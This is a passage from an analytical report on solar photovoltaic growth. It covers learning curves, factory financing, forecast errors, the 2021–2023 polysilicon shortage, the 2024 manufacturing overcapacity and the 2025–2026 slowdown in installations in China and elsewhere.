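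After 2001, plant size became the largest factor in falling costs. A typical plant could make 13 MW a year in 2001 and 1,000 MW in 2012, a 41-fold increase in the number of modules. Under the model's assumption that plant-dependent costs per module are proportional to plant size raised to the power −0.27, larger plants cut those costs by 63 percent (41^(−0.27) is 0.37).

Kavlak and colleagues also grouped the savings by the activity behind them. For 1980 to 2012, they attribute 59 percent to public and private research and development, 22 percent to economies of scale, and only 7 percent to learning by doing, the small improvements from repeating routine production that are popularly thought to explain the learning curve. If half of the research was private and companies did it because the market was growing, subsidies and other policies that enlarged the market account for about 60 percent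 of the fall in costs.

The last column mostly describes the 1980s and 1990s, because $25 of the $28 fall since 1980 came before 2001. The grouping by activity also depends on judgement. The researchers assign all gains in efficiency to research, and divide the savings on non-silicon materials equally between research and scale. They tested other assignments and found the same broad ranking. A cost equation can't measure the effect of chance events, such as a solar researcher from Sydney finding investors in Wuxi.

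Kavlak and colleagues, whose data end in 2012, used their model to estimate how much further costs could fall. With plants ten times as large, no rejects, and improvements of 25 percent in every other variable, module cost would fall to 44 percent of its 2012 level, or about 48 cents. Prices in 2020 were already less than half of that, partly because manufacturers accepted thin profits, but a difference that large also means that the technology improved faster than the scenario assumed. *Learning Curves in Prospective Life Cycle Assessment* (2025) finds that wafer thickness, sawing losses and glass thickness all kept falling as installed capacity grew. Some of the savings therefore came from using less material, and these last when profit margins recover.

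### Cost per doubling and doublings per year

A learning rate of 20 percent is compatible with any speed of growth. Under Wright's law, if production grows at a steady rate for long enough, costs fall by 6 percent a year when that rate is 20 percent, by 10 percent a year when it is 40 percent, and by 20 percent a year when production doubles every year. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) points out that a cost forecast based on production requires a separate forecast of production.

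To get a speed, one also has to know how buyers respond to price. Suppose that a 1 percent fall in cost raises annual installations by ε percent. Since cost falls as X^(−b), annual installations follow

dX/dt = k X^(bε).

Installed capacity grows exponentially if bε equals 1, but by a smaller percentage each year if bε is less than 1. The constant k determines how fast capacity grows and depends on incomes, subsidies, grids and rival fuels. With a 20 percent learning rate, cost reductions alone would sustain exponential growth only if ε were about 3.

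The record for 2010 to 2020 falls short of that. Way and colleagues report that the cost of building a solar system fell by 15 percent a year, to a fifth of its 2010 level, while annual installations rose 8.4-fold. This gives an ε of about 1.3. Costs fell faster in that decade than a 20 percent learning rate implies, but bε was still only about 0.7, which fits the slowdown in percentage growth. Buyers probably responded more strongly than this estimate suggests, because governments were withdrawing subsidies and the price buyers paid fell by less than the cost.

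It is also uncertain whether production causes the cost to fall at all. The obvious alternative to Wright's law is a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year regardless of output. Nagy and colleagues tested both on 62 technologies, using only the data available at each past date to predict later costs. Wright's law gave the most accurate predictions, with Moore's law close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) repeats the test with a different error model and again finds only a slight advantage for Wright's law. In most cases the two laws' errors are similar in size and direction.

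The two laws nearly tied because production grew roughly exponentially in almost all of Nagy and colleagues' data. When production grows exponentially, a cost that falls with production also falls exponentially with time, so the two laws make the same prediction. The economist Devendra Sahal noticed this long before these tests.

If solar production began to double every year, Moore's law and Wright's law would give different cost forecasts. With the trends that Way and colleagues report, the cost after ten years would be 35 percent of its starting level under Moore's law, which depends only on time, and about 14 percent under Wright's law. Solar data can't settle which is right, because the industry has never sustained such growth. Kavlak and colleagues trace a large share of the savings to research, which gives some reason for caution about the lower figure, because extra factories don't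 necessarily speed up laboratory work. But larger sales pay for more research, and economies of scale depend directly on output.

### Growth that manufacturers can pay for themselves

Cheaper panels attract buyers, but expanding production also requires money for new factories. Powell, Fu and colleagues (2015), in *The capital intensity of photovoltaics manufacturing*, calculated how fast a manufacturer could expand without outside support. They estimated the cost of each step in an American factory at late-2014 prices. A plant that turns polysilicon into wafers, cells and modules cost $0.68 per watt of yearly capacity, or $680 million for a plant making 1 GW a year. Including the polysilicon plant raised the cost to $1.01 per watt.

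The researchers then calculated a minimum sustainable price, at which the manufacturer earns just enough to give lenders and shareholders the 14 percent a year they require. This price was $0.85 per watt, with an operating margin of 15 percent. The operating margin is the share of sales left after running costs, overheads, research and depreciation. Since depreciation already accounts for replacing worn-out machines, the margin is what could go into expansion.

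If m is the margin, p the price per watt and k the factory cost per watt of yearly capacity, the growth that a manufacturer can finance is about

g = m p / k.

A 1 GW plant running at full output sells $850 million of modules a year and earns about $128 million. New capacity costs $680 million per gigawatt, so reinvesting those earnings adds 0.19 GW, or growth of 19 percent. Powell and colleagues also get about 19 percent from a fuller model that includes working capital and debt. At the time, the industry's manufacturing capacity had been growing by about 50 percent a year.

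The simple formula overstates growth. It ignores taxes and dividends, and it assumes that new capacity is ready for the following year. If construction takes a year longer, growth falls from 19 percent to about 16 percent. The formula also assumes full utilisation, but a factory costs the same whether or not it runs. At 63 percent utilisation, the level of 2012, growth would fall to 12 percent even with an unchanged margin, and the margin would fall too.

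Factories have become much cheaper since. In 2023 the Chinese manufacturer JinkoSolar announced a complex in Shanxi province that would make 56 GW a year of ingots, wafers, cells and modules for about 56 billion yuan. That is roughly $0.14 per watt of yearly capacity, a fifth of the American figure for 2014. Modules then sold for about 20 cents per watt, so a 15 percent margin would be 3 cents. Reinvesting 3 cents per watt in factories that cost 14 cents per watt would expand capacity by 21 percent a year, hardly more than in 2015.

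Competition can explain this result, because it tends to push the price of panels towards the level at which a factory earns its investors' required return. A factory that costs half as much needs only about half the profit to provide that return, so the ratio of profit to factory cost stays about the same. Powell and colleagues treat cheaper factories as a way to grow faster. That works as long as manufacturers keep the savings as profit, but in a crowded market most of the savings go to panel buyers. Cheaper factories then help growth indirectly, by making panels cheaper and by reducing the money a new manufacturer has to raise.

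To double its capacity every year from its own profits, a manufacturer would have to earn the full cost of a new factory within a year. In 2014 that would have required a profit of 68 cents per watt on modules selling for 85 cents per watt. In 2023 it would have required 14 cents on a price of 20 cents. Polysilicon producers had margins on that scale at the height of the 2008 shortage, but module makers never did.

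A company's earnings limit its growth only if it can't raise money elsewhere, and Chinese manufacturers had already expanded with money from foreign shareholders and state banks. Installations grew by 23 percent a year from 2015 to 2020, not far above the formula's limit, and by 37 percent a year from 2020 to 2025. Growth above that limit required banks, shareholders and local governments that were willing to pay for factories before the manufacturers had earned enough to build them.

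### Projections that fell short

The International Energy Agency publishes long-term scenarios in its yearly *World Energy Outlook*. The 2010 edition projected that world solar capacity would reach 180 GW in 2024, but it reached that level by the end of 2014. In the 2012 edition's central scenario, capacity rose from 67 GW in 2011 to about 600 GW in 2035, but actual capacity passed 600 GW in 2019. A separate IEA roadmap from 2010, meant as an ambitious path rather than a prediction, showed about 3,000 GW in 2050, roughly what the world had by the end of 2025.

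The 2012 scenario implies average additions of 22 GW a year for 24 years, about a third less than the 32 GW the world installed in 2011.

Part of the reason is that the central scenario works out the consequences of policies that governments have adopted or announced. In 2012 most solar support was temporary, and European governments were already cutting it. A model that includes only existing support will show demand fading when that support runs out, even if new governments have introduced subsidies every few years. The IEA has always described its scenarios as projections, so blaming it for a bad forecast is a little unfair, although many governments and investors used the scenarios as forecasts.

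The IEA also underestimated how fast costs would fall, as did many other forecasters. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections that nine modelling teams had made for the years 2010 to 2020. On average, the teams expected the cost of solar systems to fall by 2.6 percent a year, and none expected as much as 6 percent. Costs actually fell by 15 percent a year. Over ten years, a fall of 2.6 percent a year reduces the cost by 23 percent, while a fall of 15 percent a year reduces it by 80 percent.

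Many of these models did include a learning curve, in which building more solar lowers its cost and lower costs lead to more building. In a model, this feedback soon produces construction rates that seem impossible, so modellers capped the rate of construction and set a floor below which costs could not fall. Actual costs then fell below one floor after another. *The momentum of the solar energy transition* (2023) lists outdated price data and, in some models, the lack of any learning curve as further problems. All of these errors made forecasts of solar growth too low, so averaging many models did not remove them.

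Extrapolating past trends worked better, though it could err the other way. Using data that ended in 2009, Nagy and colleagues projected that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. They put the cost for large plants at about two thirds of the household cost, or 4 cents. IRENA later estimated that the world average for new large plants in 2020 was 5.7 cents, which was above the 4-cent projection but well inside the error range.

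Such methods have succeeded only at predicting cost. When Way and colleagues tested Wright's law on past data, they used the actual production figures for the later years and checked whether the law gave the right cost. A forecaster in 2010 would have had to guess those figures, so the tests are not evidence that anyone can predict how fast the industry will grow.

### Exponential growth or an S-curve

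Researchers who extrapolate deployment disagree about how long solar can keep growing at its past rate. Nancy Haegel of the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory has led a series of papers on terawatt-scale solar. In *Terawatt-scale photovoltaics* (2019), she and her colleagues expected the world to add another 500 GW by 2022 or 2023, for a total of 1 TW, and envisaged about 10 TW by 2030. They admitted that the industry's speed had surprised many of them. Way and colleagues also see no sign of a limit so far. In their fast scenario, solar grows at somewhat below its historical rate for about another decade, then levels off once it dominates the energy system.

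Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues (2021), in *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power compared to the growth required for global climate targets*, looked at individual countries instead. They argue that growth in each country follows an S-curve. The simplest version is

dX/dt = r X (1 − X/L),

where L is the eventual ceiling. While X is small, growth is nearly exponential at rate r. Yearly additions peak when X reaches half of L, then decline as good sites, grid capacity and public patience run out. The researchers fitted curves of this kind to national data and picked out the countries where growth had already stopped accelerating. In those countries, solar at its fastest had typically added 0.6 percent of total electricity supply a year, with the middle half of cases between 0.4 and 0.9 percent. Countries that started later did not reach higher maximum rates. Half of the scenarios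 that limit warming to 1.5 °C had solar growing by more than 1.4 percent of world supply a year, so Cherp and colleagues thought that such growth might be hard to achieve.

World growth since then has gone well past the typical national maximum. Solar generation rose by an average of 385 TWh a year between 2020 and 2025, about 1.3 percent of current world demand. IEA PVPS estimates that the panels from 2025 alone can supply twice that share. Cheap Chinese modules explain part of this growth, but annual installations outside China also rose, from about 135 GW in 2022 to 244 GW in 2024.

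An S-curve fitted to solar growth can put the ceiling too low. The growth rate of installed capacity fell after 2015, and a single S-curve through the average rates for 2010 to 2015 and 2015 to 2020 puts the world's ceiling at roughly 1,250 GW, which the world passed in 2023. Cherp and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each country and made no such claim about the world, but a national curve can mislead in the same way. German installations reached about 7.5 GW a year between 2010 and 2012, then collapsed when the government cut the feed-in tariff. For years they looked like a finished S-curve, but Germany installed 17 GW in 2024.

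Steady exponential growth doesn't fit the recent record either. Solar generation grew by an average of 27 percent a year from 2020 to 2025. If it had kept growing at the 44 percent a year that Way and colleagues measured, it would have reached about 5,300 TWh in 2025, nearly twice the actual figure. Their fast scenario allowed for some slowing, so this counts against extending the historical trend more than against their forecast. Even at 44 percent a year, solar generation would take 1.9 years to double, compared with one year for industry in the AI scenarios.

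Haegel and colleagues' projections have held up so far, with global solar capacity passing 1 TW in 2022. Their figure of 10 TW by 2030 will be harder to reach. Getting there from 2,974 GW at the end of 2025 would require average installations of about 1,400 GW a year for five years, twice the 2025 level, and SolarPower Europe expects installations to fall in 2026.

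## 2021 to 2024: near-doubling in one year, then overcapacity

Annual installations rose from 146 GW in 2020 to 601 GW in 2024, average growth of 42 percent a year. About half of the increase came in 2023, just after a two-year polysilicon shortage ended. By 2024 the world's module factories could make more than twice what customers installed.

### The surge of 2023

| Year | Annual installations (GW) | Growth | China (GW) | Rest of the world (GW) | Module production (GW) | Growth |
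|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 146 | 29% | 48 | 98 | 179 | 28% |
| 2021 | 173 | 19% | 55 | 118 | 242 | 35% |
| 2022 | 242 | 39% | 106 | 135 | 379 | 56% |
| 2023 | 465 | 92% | 279 | 186 | 612 | 62% |
| 2024 | 601 | 29% | 357 | 244 | 726 | 19% |

These figures come from Masson and colleagues. The Chinese figures for 2020 to 2023 are again the world total multiplied by the largest market's share.

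By IEA PVPS's first counts, annual solar installations grew 93 percent in 2023, from 235.8 GW in 2022 (*Trends in PV Applications 2023*, 2023) to 456 GW (Masson, de l'Epine and Kaizuka, *Trends in PV Applications 2024*, 2024). Later revisions raised both totals and lowered the growth rate to 92 percent. At that rate, installations double in just under 13 months.

The conversion of Chinese statistics from AC to DC matters more than these revisions. IEA PVPS's *Task 1 Trends Report 2024* (2024) gives a range of 235 to 277 GW for China in 2023. Using the lowest figure reduces the world total to about 423 GW and growth from 2022 to 2023 from 92 to 75 percent. This overstates the effect, because the 2022 total is similarly uncertain, but 92 percent is still nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle.

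China accounted for more than three quarters of the world's increase in solar installations in 2023. Its installations rose to 2.6 times their 2022 level. Installations in the rest of the world grew by 37 percent, faster than in any year from 2015 to 2020 but far less than a doubling.

Module production grew by only 62 percent in 2023. Installations grew faster, rising from 64 percent of production in 2022 to 76 percent in 2023. Some modules made in 2022 were probably not installed until 2023. Production is therefore the better measure of how fast factories expanded their output, and it fell well short of doubling even in the industry's best year.

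Masson and colleagues attribute the surge to climate policy, the collapse in module prices and China's efforts to absorb what its factories could make. High prices in 2021 and 2022 had also disrupted planned projects, so some demand in 2023 was probably left over from those years. Installations grew by an average of 64 percent a year over 2022 and 2023.

### The second polysilicon shortage

At the end of 2020 the world's factories could make 327 GW of modules and 218 GW of wafers a year. Polysilicon was scarcer. Solar manufacturers used 497,300 tonnes of it in 2020, according to IEA PVPS's *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications 2022* (2022), which was enough for roughly 160 GW of cells at about 3.1 grams per watt.

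When demand picked up, the spot price of polysilicon rose from $10 a kilogram at the end of December 2020 to $29 by the end of May 2021. In June the China Photovoltaic Industry Association asked the government to act. Power shortages then shut several plants, and by the end of September the price was $33. It peaked at about $38 in July 2022, after a fire at one Chinese plant and maintenance shutdowns at others.

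PV Tech's *PV industry grew to 191GW in 2021 as new production-led paradigm unfolds* calls polysilicon the only bottleneck of 2021 and reports no meaningful shortage of wafer, cell or module capacity. PV Tech's *Global module capacity to boom in 2021* reports that cell and module factories in China ran at about 30 to 60 percent of capacity that year because polysilicon and freight cost so much. The IEA reported that deliveries were late around the world and that panel prices had risen about 20 percent within a year.

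Higher polysilicon prices can account for almost all of the rise in module prices. At the July 2022 price, the 2.3 grams of polysilicon in each watt of cells cost about 9 cents, compared with about 3 cents at the start of 2021. Module prices rose from 19 to nearly 26 cents per watt over the same period. Glass and plastic film also became more expensive, but manufacturers were saving money elsewhere.

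This shortage was much milder than the one that peaked in 2008. The price of polysilicon rose about fourfold, compared with twentyfold in the earlier shortage, and module production kept growing, by 35 percent in 2021 and 56 percent in 2022. Part of that growth came from using less silicon per watt. Thinner wafers, finer saw cuts and more efficient cells reduced consumption from 3.1 grams per watt in 2020 to 2.3 grams in 2022, so each tonne of polysilicon produced a third more module capacity.

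This shortage also ended sooner, after about two years, whereas the first had lasted about five, from late 2003 to late 2008. Producers added 541,600 tonnes of yearly capacity in 2022, more than solar manufacturers had used in all of 2020. According to IEA PVPS's *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications 2023* (2023), the spot price fell to $34 by the end of November 2022, $23 by the end of December and $16 in January 2023.

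The price of polysilicon had almost tripled by the end of May 2021, and 19 months later, at the end of December 2022, it was collapsing. That interval measures how fast the market as a whole responded. It isn't the construction time of a plant, because some of the plants that opened in 2022 were probably under way before prices rose. Polysilicon projects in the mid-2000s took between 18 months and three years. If an industry doubled every year, its demand would triple in 19 months, so even a 19-month response would be slow.

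The Chinese producer GCL Technology expanded especially fast. Its fluidised-bed reactors grow silicon as small granules instead of the thick rods of the Siemens process. In 2022 GCL opened plants of this type in Xuzhou (30,000 tonnes a year), Leshan (60,000 tonnes) and Baotou (20,000 tonnes), which raised its granular silicon capacity from about 30,000 to 140,000 tonnes a year. By 2024 its capacity was 480,000 tonnes, a sixteenfold increase in about three years. Growth averaged 150 percent a year, but this was a single company that started small.

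In early 2023, once polysilicon was plentiful, wafer makers ran short of the quartz sand used to make crucibles, the vessels in which they melt polysilicon to grow crystals. Wafer prices had dropped by a third in December 2022, but they regained most of that loss by April. They then halved by June, and process improvements had ended the sand shortage by 2024.

### Which stages came close to doubling

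The table shows manufacturing capacity at the end of each year, with growth over the previous year in brackets. Polysilicon capacity includes plants that supply chip makers.

| Year | Polysilicon (thousand tonnes a year) | Wafers (GW a year) | Cells (GW a year) | Modules (GW a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 540 or more | 218 | – | 327 |
| 2021 | 813 (up to about 50%) | 415 (90%) | 441 | 483 (48%) |
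| 2022 | 1,355 (67%) | 683 (65%) | 599 (36%) | 717 (48%) |
| 2023 | 2,487 (84%) | 974 (43%) | 1,032 (72%) | 1,103 (54%) |
| 2024 | 3,250 (31%) | 1,395 (43%) | 1,427 (38%) | 1,405 (27%) |

The 2020 polysilicon figure is a lower limit, calculated by adding what solar manufacturers used that year to the slightly less than 40,000 tonnes used for chips. The other figures come from the annual IEA PVPS reports.

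No stage doubled its world capacity in any calendar year the table covers. Wafer capacity came closest, growing 90 percent in 2021 from 218 GW. That figure is net of the lines manufacturers closed for older wafers made of many small crystals. Capacity for the single-crystal wafers that replaced them grew faster and may well have doubled.

Polysilicon plants had been the industry's bottleneck and the slowest part of the chain to build, yet their capacity tripled in the two years to the end of 2023. Measured in panels, capacity grew even more because each watt required less silicon. Dividing each year's tonnage by that year's grams per watt gives capacity for about 300 GW of panels at the end of 2021, 590 GW at the end of 2022 and 1,130 GW at the end of 2023, or growth of 96 and 92 percent. The 2021 figure was already larger than that year's entire world solar market.

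Almost all of the new polysilicon capacity was in China, where capacity rose by 98 percent in 2023, from 1.16 to 2.3 million tonnes. In the rest of the world it stayed just under 200,000 tonnes. Chinese cell capacity grew by 84 percent in the same year, from 506 to 930 GW.

Module manufacturing capacity in the United States more than doubled in 2023, from about 15 GW to 35 GW, as eight companies opened 20 GW of new capacity. This was easier than doubling the whole supply chain, because the new plants depended on imported cells. The only large American producer of solar cells that year was First Solar, whose thin-film panels contain no silicon wafers.

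Even during the boom, polysilicon producers built less than analysts expected. In pv magazine's *IEA PVPS expects polysilicon prices to stabilize by end of 2023* (2022), Izumi Kaizuka of RTS Corporation, which compiles the factory data for IEA PVPS, predicted that world capacity would double in 2022. IEA PVPS expected at least 1.65 million tonnes by the end of that year and later said capacity could exceed 2.8 million by the end of 2023. Actual capacity was 18 percent below the 2022 figure and 11 percent below the 2023 figure, so some planned plants must have opened late or not at all.

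In October 2023, IEA PVPS thought that Chinese wafer capacity might exceed 790 GW by the end of the year. World wafer capacity turned out to be 974 GW, nearly all of it in China.

### How companies paid for the factories

Masson and colleagues attribute the Chinese expansion mainly to private investment. City governments and state banks had helped finance the industry's earlier growth, but in 2021 and 2022 polysilicon producers earned enough to pay for a great deal of expansion themselves.

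A rough calculation shows how quickly polysilicon producers could pay for new plants. If they could at least cover their costs at $10 a kilogram in 2020, they earned an extra $28 on every kilogram they sold at the July 2022 spot price of $38. Powell and colleagues' calculations of American factory costs for 2014 imply about $60 for each kilogram of yearly polysilicon capacity, so the extra income would have paid for a new plant of the same size in about two years. Chinese plants were probably much cheaper. If they cost a fifth as much as American ones, as JinkoSolar's wafer-to-module complex did, the payback would have taken about five months.

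Taxes and long-term contracts at lower prices would lengthen these times. Still, a producer earning this much could pay to double its capacity with about a year's profits.

Profits also attracted newcomers. According to PV Tech's *Global solar PV capacity to increase 1TW annually by 2030*, the consultancy InfoLink expected new entrants to reduce the five largest polysilicon producers' share of capacity from 72 percent to between 65 and 70 percent. The number of polysilicon manufacturers in China rose from 12 in January 2022 to 15 by the end of the year, and five more companies entered in 2023.

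In the United States, government support was decisive. The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 offers manufacturers tax credits, including $3 for each kilogram of polysilicon. By June 2024, the world price had fallen to $4.36 per kilogram, so the credit was worth more than two thirds of it. Even so, CubicPV cancelled a planned American wafer factory of 10 GW a year. India subsidised factories through a production-linked scheme, and its module capacity reached 61 GW a year by the end of 2024.

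These programmes added to the world's surplus because they were meant to replace Chinese imports whether or not the world needed more factories. But module capacity outside China was only about 250 GW a year at the end of 2024, less than a fifth of the world total.

### Capacity and demand in 2024

| Stage | Capacity at the end of 2024 (GW a year) | Production in 2024 (GW) | Utilisation | China's share of production |
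|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | 1,625 | 950 | 58% | 93% |
| Wafers | 1,395 | 804 | 58% | 97% |
| Cells | 1,427 | 753 | 53% | 90% |
| Modules | 1,405 | 726 | 52% | 86% |

The world installed between 553 and 601 GW in 2024. Module factories could have made at least 2.3 times as much.

That ratio exaggerates the change, because module capacity had been more than double annual installations since 2020. Module utilisation stayed between 50 and 56 percent from 2020 to 2024, but the main reason for idle capacity shifted from a shortage of affordable silicon in 2021 to a lack of customers in 2024.

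Polysilicon utilisation shows the change much better. It fell from 92 percent in 2022 to 84 percent in 2023 and 68 percent in 2024, calculated by dividing each year's production by the average of capacity at the start and end of the year.

The capacity figures also include old and idle factories that could no longer compete. IEA PVPS puts effective module capacity in 2023 at 700 to 800 GW a year, well below the 1,103 GW in its statistics. By that estimate, module factories ran at roughly 80 percent of effective capacity in 2023, and much of the surplus was in factories that could no longer compete.

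EVWind's *Global photovoltaic capacity will reach 1.6 TW in 2023* (2024) cites an IEA PVPS estimate that 150 GW of unsold modules were in inventories worldwide. Between 2021 and 2024, manufacturers made 478 GW more modules than customers are known to have installed. Unsold stock can't explain all of that gap. Replacement panels and unrecorded rooftop installations account for some of it, and the production count may be too high. For 2022, IEA PVPS counted 379 GW of production, whereas PV Tech's *PV industry production hits 310GW of modules in 2022* (2022) had reported expected production of about 310 GW.

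Prices fell at every stage of production. Polysilicon dropped from $38 a kilogram in July 2022 to $7.28 at the end of 2023 and $4.42 at the end of 2024, a fall of 88 percent. Cells went from 17.5 cents per watt in June 2022 to 3.3 cents at the end of 2024, and modules from nearly 26 cents to 7.8 cents. These comparisons slightly understate the fall because the cells and modules on sale in 2024 were a more efficient type.

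By then many companies were selling below cost. The Chinese industry association put the cost of making a standard module in December 2024 at 0.692 yuan per watt, or about 9.5 cents, 1.7 cents above the market price. The two figures may treat tax differently, so the loss per watt is approximate. At that rate, the loss on the 93 GW shipped that year by JinkoSolar, the largest seller, would total about $1.6 billion. A growing number of manufacturers reported net losses for 2024. *Trends of PV industry* (Kaizuka and Okazaki, 2026) reports that the losses continued into 2025, when Tongwei, the largest cell maker, expected to lose 9 to 10 billion yuan.

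Gaëtan Masson, who manages the IEA PVPS market reports, had warned that the pressure on manufacturers "threatens the viability of the entire PV manufacturing industry", according to PV Tech's *PV deployment grows amid 'unsustainable' manufacturing landscape*. By the end of May 2024, at least nine of China's 17 polysilicon companies had reportedly stopped production, for maintenance or other reasons. More than half of the wafer makers had cut or halted output.

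The unused factories help show how fast solar could have grown. Doubling installations again in 2024 would have meant installing 930 GW. Effective module capacity was 700 to 800 GW at the start of the year, manufacturers added about 300 GW during it, and warehouses held perhaps 150 GW of modules. Polysilicon plants could supply more than 1,100 GW. The supply chain could therefore have come close to supporting a second near-doubling, but installations grew by 29 percent because customers and grids didn't take more.

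### Why the factories overshot

As in the first glut, investors had all responded to the same high price. A new polysilicon plant would be very profitable at $30 a kilogram, but that price would last only if most investors did not build. Instead, their plants opened at about the same time. In 2022 the consultancy Clean Energy Associates expected six polysilicon plants to reach full output in a single quarter (*End-of-year polysilicon capacities expected to reach 295 GW in 2022*).

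Falling prices did little to stop the plants already under construction. The price began to fall steeply at the end of 2022, but producers added another 1.9 million tonnes of yearly capacity over the next two years, more than all the world's plants had when the fall began. A company that has spent most of the money for a plant loses less by finishing it than by abandoning it, as long as the selling price will at least cover running costs. Many owners probably also expected their new plants to outlast older, more expensive ones.

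Fast growth makes this kind of mistake larger. Suppose that plants take τ years to build, that investors order enough of them for demand to grow by a fraction g each year, and that demand actually grows by a fraction h. When the plants open, capacity exceeds demand by a factor of

((1 + g) / (1 + h))^τ.

If factories take two years to build and demand grows 30 percent a year, investors who planned for 40 percent growth end up with 1.2 times the capacity they need, and those who planned for a yearly doubling end up with 2.4 times. If installations had kept growing at the 2023 rate, they would have reached about 1,700 GW in 2025, more than the factories of 2024 could have supplied.

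Investors had reasons to build even if they did not expect such growth. IEA PVPS notes that some module makers expanded their own wafer production to depend less on suppliers. Trina Solar, long a module maker, even built a polysilicon plant in Qinghai. Each decision reduced one company's risk, but the specialist suppliers were expanding too, so the industry built some of the same capacity twice.

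A change in cell design added still more. In 2022, about 88 percent of silicon cells were a type called PERC. Manufacturers then switched to TOPCon, which turns more sunlight into electricity. TOPCon's market share rose from 3 percent in 2021 to 9 percent in 2022, about 30 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024. Multiplied by total cell production, these shares imply TOPCon output of roughly 8, 35, 190 and 530 GW in those four years.

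TOPCon cell production more than doubled three years in a row, while solar installations have never more than doubled even two years in a row. TOPCon could grow so fast because it was replacing PERC in an existing market, with wafers, module factories and customers already in place. Cell makers had to invest in TOPCon to keep their customers even when the industry had too many factories, and PERC lines that could no longer compete were still counted as capacity.

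## 2025 and 2026: falling demand and attempts to close factories

Growth in annual installations slowed to 16 percent in 2025, when the world installed 698 GW, according to IEA PVPS. The market research firm CRU estimates 670 GW for 2025 and expects about 590 GW in 2026, according to TaiyangNews' *PV Market Faces Lower Demand And Persistent Overcapacity*. That would be a 12 percent drop and the first fall in annual installations since 2012.

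The building boom in polysilicon plants had also ended. Chinese plants could make about 3.2 million tonnes a year in January 2026, judging by the figures in pv magazine's *China's competition regulator halts $7 billion plan to consolidate polysilicon industry*. That is about as much as the whole world's plants could make at the end of 2024. Polysilicon production fell in 2025 for the first time since 2013, according to the honorary chairman of the China Photovoltaic Industry Association, cited in PV Tech's *Chinese polysilicon leaders warned off coordination over monopoly concerns* (2026).

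### The rush before China's pricing reform

CRU expects the world market to shrink mainly because of China, where installations in the first five months of 2026 were 70 percent lower than a year earlier. They were only 25 percent lower than in the same months of 2024, which implies that installations in early 2025 were exceptionally high, at about 2.5 times the early 2024 level (0.75 / 0.30 = 2.5).

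Developers were hurrying to connect plants before 1 June 2025. Chinese grid companies had bought much of the country's solar power at a fixed price, close to the regulated price of coal power in each province. In February the government announced that plants connected from 1 June would have to sell their output at market prices. Provincial auctions still give new plants some protection. For part of its output, a plant with a winning bid receives a top-up when the market price is below the auction price, and pays money back when the market price is above it. But developers now have to commit to projects with much less certainty about what the power will earn. A solar plant also tends to earn less than the average market price, because other solar plants in the region sell during the same sunny hours.

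The rush brought forward some projects, but that doesn't explain the whole slump. In October 2026, 17 months after the deadline, China added only 12.9 GW, according to the *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026). This was close to the monthly average for the first nine months of the year. *Chinas Photovoltaik-Zubau sinkt in den ersten drei Quartalen 2026 um 54 Prozent* (2026) puts the total for those nine months at 110.8 GW, down 54%, which implies about 241 GW in the same period of 2025.

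China's installed solar capacity reached 1.33 TW in October 2026, 16.3 percent more than a year earlier, according to WAM's *China's installed power capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts* (2026). At that rate it would double every 4.6 years. IEA PVPS's figures imply that it grew by 40 percent in 2025, fast enough to double every 2.1 years.

These official figures, which are in AC units, allow a rough check of CRU's forecast. China added about 186 GW in the twelve months to October 2026. If it installs as much in the last two months of 2026 as it did in the last two of 2025, the total for 2026 will also be about 186 GW, down around 120 GW from more than 300 GW in 2025. CRU expects the world total to fall by only 80 GW, so installations outside China would have to rise by at least 40 GW. This is plausible, because they rose by 39 GW in 2025, and Chinese exports of cells and modules grew by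 12 percent in the first five months of 2026. But the Chinese fall is larger in DC units, so CRU's forecast may be a little high.

CRU expects growth to resume in 2027, but more slowly than before. In its optimistic scenario, the world installs about 1 TW a year by 2030. Alex Barrows, the firm's head of solar research, says this is becoming harder to reach, partly because China's new five-year plan sets relatively weak targets.

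### Grids, permits and midday prices

Panels were cheap and plentiful in both years. In a growing number of markets, the main constraint has shifted from module costs to permits, grid connections and the risk that a plant's power will be unwanted, according to Melodie de l'Epine, lead author of IEA PVPS's market report, in pv magazine's *Solar approaches 3 TW, but the industry faces new challenges*.

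Simple arithmetic shows why this happens while solar still supplies a modest share of electricity. If solar panels supply a share s of a country's electricity over a year and have a capacity factor c, then

rated power of all panels / average electricity demand = s / c.

If a country's solar panels average 13 percent of their rated output (a capacity factor of 13 percent) and supply 13 percent of its electricity, their combined rating equals its average demand. The panels never all reach their rated output at once, but on a bright spring weekend they can supply most of the demand. Some other power stations can't easily shut down for a few hours, so the grid then has too much power.

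IEA PVPS estimates that solar panels in China could supply just over 13 percent of its electricity and those in the European Union almost 15 percent. In Spain and Greece the figure is at least 31 percent. Panels could supply more than 10 percent of each country's electricity in 35 countries, up from 18 in 2023.

In the United States, a typical power project completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation, up from less than two years in 2008, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Even a new polysilicon plant rarely takes as long as the 2023 projects did. American solar installations fell to 43 GW in 2025, and the country dropped out of the top three markets for the first time since 2019. De l'Epine lists grid connections among the causes, along with higher interest rates, more expensive structural and electrical parts, and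 uncertainty about policy under a new administration. The fall therefore doesn't measure the effect of grid limits alone.

In a survey by the same laboratory, American wind and solar developers said they had cancelled about a third of the projects for which they had sought siting permits over five years. The main reasons included local rules, local opposition and problems with grid connections.

California's grid operator curtailed 3.4 TWh of wind and solar power in 2024, 29 percent more than in 2023. Nearly all of it was solar. About 3 GW of panels would generate 3.4 TWh in a year at the world's average capacity factor. In Greece, curtailment keeps solar's actual share of supply well below its theoretical 31 percent.

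German wholesale electricity prices were below zero for 457 hours in 2024, about 5 percent of the year. Prices go negative when some plants would lose more by stopping than by paying someone to take their power. Many of these hours are around midday in spring and summer, so they affect much more than 5 percent of a solar plant's output.

Batteries can store midday solar power for the evening, and China is adding them quickly. Its storage fleet, not counting pumped hydro, could hold 435 gigawatt-hours (GWh) at the end of September 2026, according to pv magazine's *China's energy storage fleet grows to 167 GW as utilization improves* (2026). At a capacity factor of 13 percent, China's solar panels generate about 4,100 GWh on an average day, so the fleet could store roughly a tenth of that. The storage China added in the first nine months of 2026 could hold about a quarter of the daily output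 of the panels it added in the same period. The fleet's power rating grew by 63 percent in a year, which is a doubling time of 1.4 years.

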